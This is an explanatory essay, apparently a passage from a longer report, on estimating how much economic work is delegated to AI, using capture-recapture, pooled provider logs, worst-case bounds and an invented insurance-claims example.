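Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and later catching more. The share of the second catch that has marks gives an idea of how much of the lake's population they caught the first time. The method is called capture-recapture, and its simplest formula is:

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

Provider B has 30 of A's 60 customers, or half. If B also has half of the firms that A doesn't serve, then its 50 customers are half of all firms, which gives an estimate of 100 firms. The two providers serve 80 firms between them, so 20 are on neither list. Those 20 may not use AI at all, so the estimate of 100 isn't necessarily a count of AI users.

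The formula also assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that having one provider doesn't make a firm any more or less likely to have the other. That is unlikely, because large firms tend to buy more of everything. Suppose there are really 200 firms, all of which use some AI service:

| Firms | Number | Use A | Use B | Use both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 50 | 40 | 35 | 28 |
| Small | 150 | 20 | 15 | 2 |
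| **All** | **200** | **60** | **50** | **30** |

The formula again gives 100, half the true number. Applying it to each row separately gives the correct numbers, 50 large firms and 150 small ones. Researchers can make this correction because they can look up a firm's size, but they can't look up a manager's enthusiasm for new tools, which may matter just as much.

The estimate can also be too high. If many firms sign exclusive deals and only 10 use both providers, the formula gives 300. Missed links also inflate the estimate. Finding only 20 of 30 shared customers would raise it from 100 to 150.

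Firms that use only models on their own machines can never appear on a provider's list. If the town had 50 more of them, the lists would still contain 60 and 50 firms with 30 in common, and the formula would still give 100. Adding more providers can help researchers model how the lists depend on one another, but it can't reveal these firms.

### What existed at the end of 2026

The closest thing to an official pool is the Department of Labor's AI Workforce Hub. The department's *AI Workforce Hub* page lists 41 founding partners that have committed to share data and insights, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, as well as employers and payroll companies. Anthropic wasn't on the list in July. In April, before the hub opened, FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub* quoted the department's chief innovation officer, Taylor Stockton, as saying that many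 of the companies involved had never shared data with the government in this way.

Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026) reports that the department has signed memorandums of understanding with many technology companies. Acting Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling named OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon among those sharing data. He said the data would help show how businesses use AI and the findings would be public. That is far less than a promise to count tasks or link customers across providers. The companies may be sending anything from detailed usage tables to their own forecasts of adoption.

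OpenRouter's records are a partial pool of usage across several providers, and they had grown to about two quadrillion tokens by the time of *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026).

Proposals go further than the existing agreements. Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* (2025) suggests that the hub agree standards for usage data with the leading developers, including Anthropic and xAI. Researchers could then link the data to records of employment and pay by occupation from companies such as ADP and LinkedIn. EIG also wants large AI companies to standardise their usage data. EconoTimes' *U.S. AI Task Force Urges Action* (2026) reports that on 2 December a task force organised by the Special Competitive Studies Project and Nvidia proposed a data partnership run by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The partnership has no confirmed government funding.

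### Competition law and confidentiality

Competition law restricts what rivals can tell one another, because detailed, recent information about customers or prices can help them avoid competing. For years, American authorities said they wouldn't normally challenge certain exchanges of price and wage data in healthcare. To qualify, an exchange had to be run by a third party and use data more than three months old. Each published figure had to combine data from at least five firms, with no firm supplying more than a quarter of it. Companies in other industries followed the same rules until the authorities withdrew them in 2023.

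AI providers would struggle to meet that old standard. Costa puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at 88% to 89% of business spending on language models, so at least one of them must have more than a quarter. MPC wouldn't solve this, because the result can still reveal the inputs it hides. In the example with 1,100 claims, OpenAI could subtract its own 600 and learn Anthropic's exact figure.

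An agency could reduce the problem by collecting the data in confidence and publishing only rounded or delayed figures. The Workforce Transparency Act would require data to be at least 91 days old, which looks like the old three-month rule, but the Act doesn't exempt participants from competition law. Task counts are also less sensitive than prices, although a provider would still benefit from knowing that a rival was winning most of the insurance work.

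Customer confidentiality is harder to get around. The bill excludes anything that a provider's contracts or published policies forbid it to disclose. If banks and hospitals refuse to let providers use their data for statistics, the pool will lack their records, however secure the pool is. Some customers may agree if the pool uses MPC, as Boston employers did, but MPC doesn't override a contract.

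### The danger of seeing everything

Pooled records could show whoever controls them in detail which firms and public services depend on AI. A government could use that information to pressure particular companies, and a thief could use it to choose targets. Trust in official statistics is already strained. Axios notes that President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2025, accusing her without evidence of rigging the data.

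With MPC there is no central store to steal, but someone still decides which calculations to run. Anyone who can get the total for all hospitals in a city, and then the total for all but one, can subtract to find the omitted hospital's figure. The host would need to limit such queries and leave out small groups, as Anthropic does in its own reports.

### Incentives and cost

*Grounding AI Policy* says that AI companies withhold usage data partly to protect users' privacy and partly to keep competitors from benefiting. Their support for the Senate bill suggests that they will share something, but the bill makes sharing voluntary and forbids agencies to hold a refusal against them. The Conference Board's *Policy Backgrounder* warns that firms with more sensitive effects on their workforce may decline to take part. A provider whose customers were replacing many staff could also stay out. A law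 requiring every large provider to report would prevent this, and Massachusetts shows that secure computation can work alongside a legal duty.

Adding up the numbers would cost little compared with agreeing on definitions, matching customers and getting each company's lawyers, engineers and privacy staff to approve the result. Boston University describes the Massachusetts report as the product of more than a decade of work, even though employers already knew how many people they employed and what they paid them. AI companies would first have to agree on what counts as a delegated task.

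### Which gaps pooling closes

| Gap in one provider's logs | Effect of pooling |
|---|---|
| Customers who use several providers | Closes it for the providers that join, if they link their records |
| Customers who switch providers | Closes it for moves between members |
| Traffic under zero data retention | Leaves it, unless providers count tasks as they pass or customers report them |
| Traffic through cloud companies | Closes it only if those companies join and their contracts allow it |
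| Models on private hardware | Leaves it |
| AI-written scripts | Leaves it, because the scripts' later runs are in no provider's logs |
| Work that people do without AI | Leaves it |

Pooling would improve estimates of how people use hosted AI, because the records would cover more of that use. Researchers would still need the total number of claims, from insurers or an official source, to convert a pooled count of claims into the share delegated to AI.

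## Combine the figures and compare what each observer can conclude

Suppose an official source supplies that total, and that insurers in one country decide 10 million claims a year. In this invented example, AI decides 6 million of them and people decide the other 4 million, so the delegated share is 60%. AI reaches its decisions in five ways:

| How AI decides the claims | Millions a year |
|---|---|
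| Provider A's models, in logs that A can read | 0.6 |
| Provider A's models, under ZDR or through a cloud company | 0.9 |
| Other providers' models | 1.5 |
| Open-weight models on insurers' own machines | 1.0 |
| AI-written rules that run without a model | 2.0 |
| **All AI decisions** | **6.0** |

The table counts each claim once, and the insurers act on every decision in it. AI both chose and wrote the rules in the fifth row, so the claims in that row count as delegated.

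### What each observer can prove

A single conversation proves that AI decided one claim. Provider A's readable logs prove that AI decided 600,000 claims, or 6% of the total. The logs contain nothing about the other 9.4 million, which may have been decided by people, other AI systems, or a mix of the two. A can therefore conclude only that AI decided between 6% and 100% of all claims.

Economists call these limits worst-case bounds. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, gives a general formula for them, which in this example becomes:

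lowest share = f × s

highest share = f × s + (1 − f)

Here f is coverage, the fraction of all claims that the observer has records of, and s is AI's share of those recorded claims. AI's share of all claims is lowest if it decided none of the missing claims and highest if it decided all of them. The gap between the lowest and highest figures is the missing fraction, 1 − f. Collecting more data doesn't narrow the gap if the same fraction is still missing.

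A provider logs only claims that AI decided, so s is always 1 and the highest possible share is f + (1 − f), or 100%, whatever f is. Even a provider that logged all 6 million AI decisions couldn't rule out 100% from its logs alone. Lowering the upper limit requires records of claims that people decided.

| Observer | AI decisions it can count | What it can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 1 | more than 0% |
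| A's readable logs | 0.6 million | 6% to 100% |
| A, if it also counts its ZDR and cloud traffic | 1.5 million | 15% to 100% |
| All providers, if they count that traffic too | 3.0 million | 30% to 100% |
| An accurate survey of insurers | 6.0 million | 60% |
| The same survey, if insurers leave out AI-written rules | 4.0 million | 40% |

The 30% figure depends on every provider counting work it doesn't store. If the other providers, like A, could read only 40% of the claims they handle, the pool would contain 1.2 million claims and prove only 12%.

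The survey gives a single figure because insurers know which claims their staff decided as well as which ones they delegated. But that figure, 40%, can mislead readers because it looks exact and is 20 points too low, whereas A's "at least 6%" is weak but true.

### Why logs can show that delegation is common but not that it is rare

If A's count rose to 5.5 million, A could conclude that AI decides most insurance claims. However low the count was, A couldn't conclude that AI decides few of them, because insurers may delegate many claims to AI outside A's logs. A high count also wouldn't show how close delegation is to total, because either people or other AI could be deciding the remaining claims.

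Ecologists have the same difficulty with museum specimens and chance sightings, which show where people found a species but not where they looked and found nothing. Fithian, Elith and colleagues (2014), in *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models*, point out that the records would look the same if trees were twice as common and people recorded each one half as often. More records of the same kind can't separate the two cases. Fithian and colleagues estimate that in south-eastern Australia, a eucalypt near Sydney was about 10,000 times as likely to be recorded as one in rugged inland country. Wang, Samarasekara and Stone, in *A machine learning method for estimating the probability of presence*, say that estimating absolute probabilities from such data is "an ill-defined problem" that can't be solved without an additional assumption.

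A single provider can see relative patterns more easily than totals. In *The Jagged Global Economy*, the exposure of a country's work to AI accounted for 77% of the variation between countries in Anthropic's usage data, 81% in OpenAI's and 61% in Microsoft's. A provider could therefore learn a fair amount from its own logs about which countries use AI most, although all three companies may miss the same kinds of country. The provider still couldn't tell how much work any of those countries had delegated.

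### A fall that didn't happen

If one insurer moves 0.3 million claims to ZDR terms, A's visible count halves, from 0.6 million to 0.3 million, while AI still decides 6 million claims overall. A would be right to say that the share is at least 3%, but wrong to say that delegation had halved.

Coding moved from the Claude app to the first-party API, which had a similar effect on the app's logs. According to Anthropic, from August 2025 to February 2026 the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% in the app and rose by 14% in the API.

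A can correct the false trend in the example because it knows which customer changed its terms and still bills that customer for the traffic. If it compares only claims that were on the same terms in both years, it finds 0.3 million in each year, so there is no fall. A cannot make this correction if the insurer moves the claims to a competitor or to its own server.

A also can't carry last year's minimum forward, because delegation can fall, for example when an insurer takes claims back from AI. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) could carry its minimum forward because it counted everyone who had ever had the virus, a number that can't fall.

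### The provider's advantages and the agency's

The provider can detect changes much faster than an agency with a yearly survey. Anthropic can see that requests for recipes are 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. If a storm damaged thousands of homes, A could tell by the next morning whether insurers were sending it more claims. The agency might never learn that the extra delegation came from one storm.

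A can also see far more detail than a questionnaire could collect. One of Anthropic's categories covers financial analysis and valuation of specific companies, and a questionnaire that listed every task this specific would be too long for anyone to complete. In the example, A could report whether insurers ask its AI to decide water-damage claims or only to summarise the files.

Even if A knew its market share, it would underestimate how many claims AI decides. A's models decide half of the claims that go through any provider, so A could double its own count. Doubling the 0.6 million claims it can read gives 12%, and doubling all 1.5 million gives 30%. Both estimates miss the other 3 million AI decisions, which don't go through a provider.

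The agency's advantage depends on insurers answering its survey. Suppose insurers that handle 30% of claims ignore it, and AI decides 60% of claims at the insurers that respond. Without further assumptions, the true share of claims decided by AI could be from 42% to 72%. With a response rate as low as the Census Bureau's 10%, the range would be hardly narrower than A's.

Even then, the agency can adjust for the insurers that didn't reply, because they are on its list. It can also treat missing answers differently depending on why they are missing. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) did this with HIV test results from Malawi, some of which were missing for reasons unrelated to infection, such as careless data collection. The study assumed only that people whose results were missing for those reasons resembled the people with results. In the insurance survey, two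 thirds of the missing claims might belong to insurers whose forms went to an old address. If those insurers resemble the ones that replied, the range shrinks from 42–72% to 54–64%.

Logs can also show that a survey is badly wrong. If insurers told the agency that AI decides 20% of claims, pooled logs with 3 million AI-decided claims would prove the figure too low. They couldn't show that the 40% figure is wrong, because the missing 2 million decisions come from rules that never call a model. Anthropic expects Claude's effects to show up in employment and productivity figures as much as in its logs.

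### What would narrow A's range

A could lower the upper limit by asking its customers how many claims their staff decide. Suppose the insurers in A's readable logs handle 2 million claims a year, and they tell A that AI of any kind decides 1.4 million and people decide the other 0.6 million. The share for the whole country must then be between 14% and 94%.

Statisticians have long complained that such ranges are too wide. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) says William Cochran used worst-case bounds for surveys with missing answers in 1953 but gave them up for this reason. The textbook adds that the method is more powerful when combined with other assumptions. Manski accepts that people want narrower answers, but warns that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible. He thinks researchers should say so when the assumptions they can defend leave a wide range.

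Assuming which of two groups has the higher rate can narrow an estimate, even without assuming how much higher it is. By 6 April 2020, fewer than 2% of people in Illinois, New York and Italy had taken a Covid test, so the results alone were almost no help in estimating how many people had caught the virus. Manski and Molinari assumed that infection was no more common among untested people than among tested people, since most places tested mainly people with symptoms or known contacts. Together with limits on how often tests were wrong, this assumption lowered the highest possible infection rate to 52% in Illinois, 65% in New York and 51% in Italy.

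A could similarly assume that other insurers delegate at most 70% of their claims, the share its own customers delegate. That would make the range 14% to 70%. The assumption is true in this example, because the other insurers delegate 4.6 million of their 8 million claims, or 57.5%. But A has no equivalent of the rules on who could get a test, and an insurer that runs its own models could easily delegate more than A's customers.

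Assumptions can also determine the answer before anyone looks at the data. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, found that Manski and Molinari had assumed that between 10% and 40% of negative results were wrong, so their upper limit on infection prevalence could never fall below 40%, even if every test came back negative. Stoye instead set limits on the share of infected people that a test detects, which allows the upper limit to fall much further. A would make a similar mistake if it assumed that other insurers delegate at least 40% of their claims. They handle 80% of all claims, so A's estimate could never be lower than 32%, whatever its own customers reported.

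A could also borrow a correction from a different kind of work. Fithian and colleagues assumed that collectors favour the same places whichever species they record, and used systematic surveys of some species to correct the sightings of others. If an agency had measured how many invoices firms of each size delegate, A could work out which sizes its invoice logs over-represent and adjust its claims data in the same way. This would fail if insurers kept claims out of A's logs but not invoices, as many probably would.

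Better data would remove most of this guesswork, and the best data are in the insurers' own files. An agency could randomly sample claims from those files and trace who or what decided each one.

### What none of these counts show

AI could decide 60% of claims in each of two countries, with insurers in the first keeping enough trained staff to take the work back. Insurers in the second could have dismissed those staff five years ago, with nobody learning the job since. A's logs could look the same in both countries, and so could survey results that covered only who decides the claims. The difference matters a great deal to the worry that Kulveit and colleagues raise, because a country that can take the work back has lost much less control.

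In Anthropic's survey, about 68% of respondents said they learn more with AI, and people who delegated more were about as likely to say so as people who delegated less. But respondents were judging themselves, and Anthropic says the results "do not rule out skill erosion". A survey of Claude users would also probably miss most of the dismissed claims staff.

A practical test would be to give claims staff a random set of files to process without AI and record how long they take and how many mistakes they make. Repeating the test every year would show whether they were losing the skill. Counting the remaining staff would also help, because ten adjusters, however skilled, couldn't take back 6 million claims.

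### Does the argument for monitoring misuse carry over?

AI companies argue that they should keep business data because some misuse is visible only across many requests. The same reasoning supports looking at more than one conversation to measure delegation, but it gives much less support to the idea that one provider can judge delegation across the whole economy.

Someone searching for misuse looks for signs of harm, and finding one serious attack is useful even if nobody knows how many others there are. An ordinary insurance claim has no such signs, and the claim that takes AI's share of decisions past one half looks just like the one before it. Identifying that claim requires counting all claims, including those that people decide.

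A provider can also act on misuse by closing the account, but customers who delegate decisions to AI have done nothing wrong. If A refused to decide insurance claims, its customers could send them to another provider, and the share decided by AI might not change.

The asymmetry also applies to misuse. A provider that catches 50 attacks knows there were at least 50, but it can't conclude that attacks are rare, because attackers may use other models or avoid detection.

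### A checklist for claims about the whole economy

A reader can ask six questions when a provider uses its logs to make a claim about the economy:

1. What is the total? A share of Claude conversations is different from a share of all insurance claims.
2. Does the provider claim that something is common, or that it is rare? Its logs can support only the first.
3. Did the provider count each piece of work once, and did customers use the results?
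4. Which products and customers do the logs leave out, and did this change between the dates compared?
5. What did the provider assume about work it can't see? *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends showing how much each added assumption narrows the range.
6. Has anyone checked the result against a source that includes people who don't use AI?

Anthropic's finding that Claude has performed at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs answers the second question fairly well. If the labels are right, AI has reached at least that many jobs, and other providers' records could only raise the number. The finding answers the first question less well, because it isn't a share of all the work in those jobs. Anthropic also reports that the figure barely changed between November 2025 and February 2026. Delegation could still have grown over that period, because an insurer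 could go from delegating one claim to delegating all of them without adding a new task to the count.
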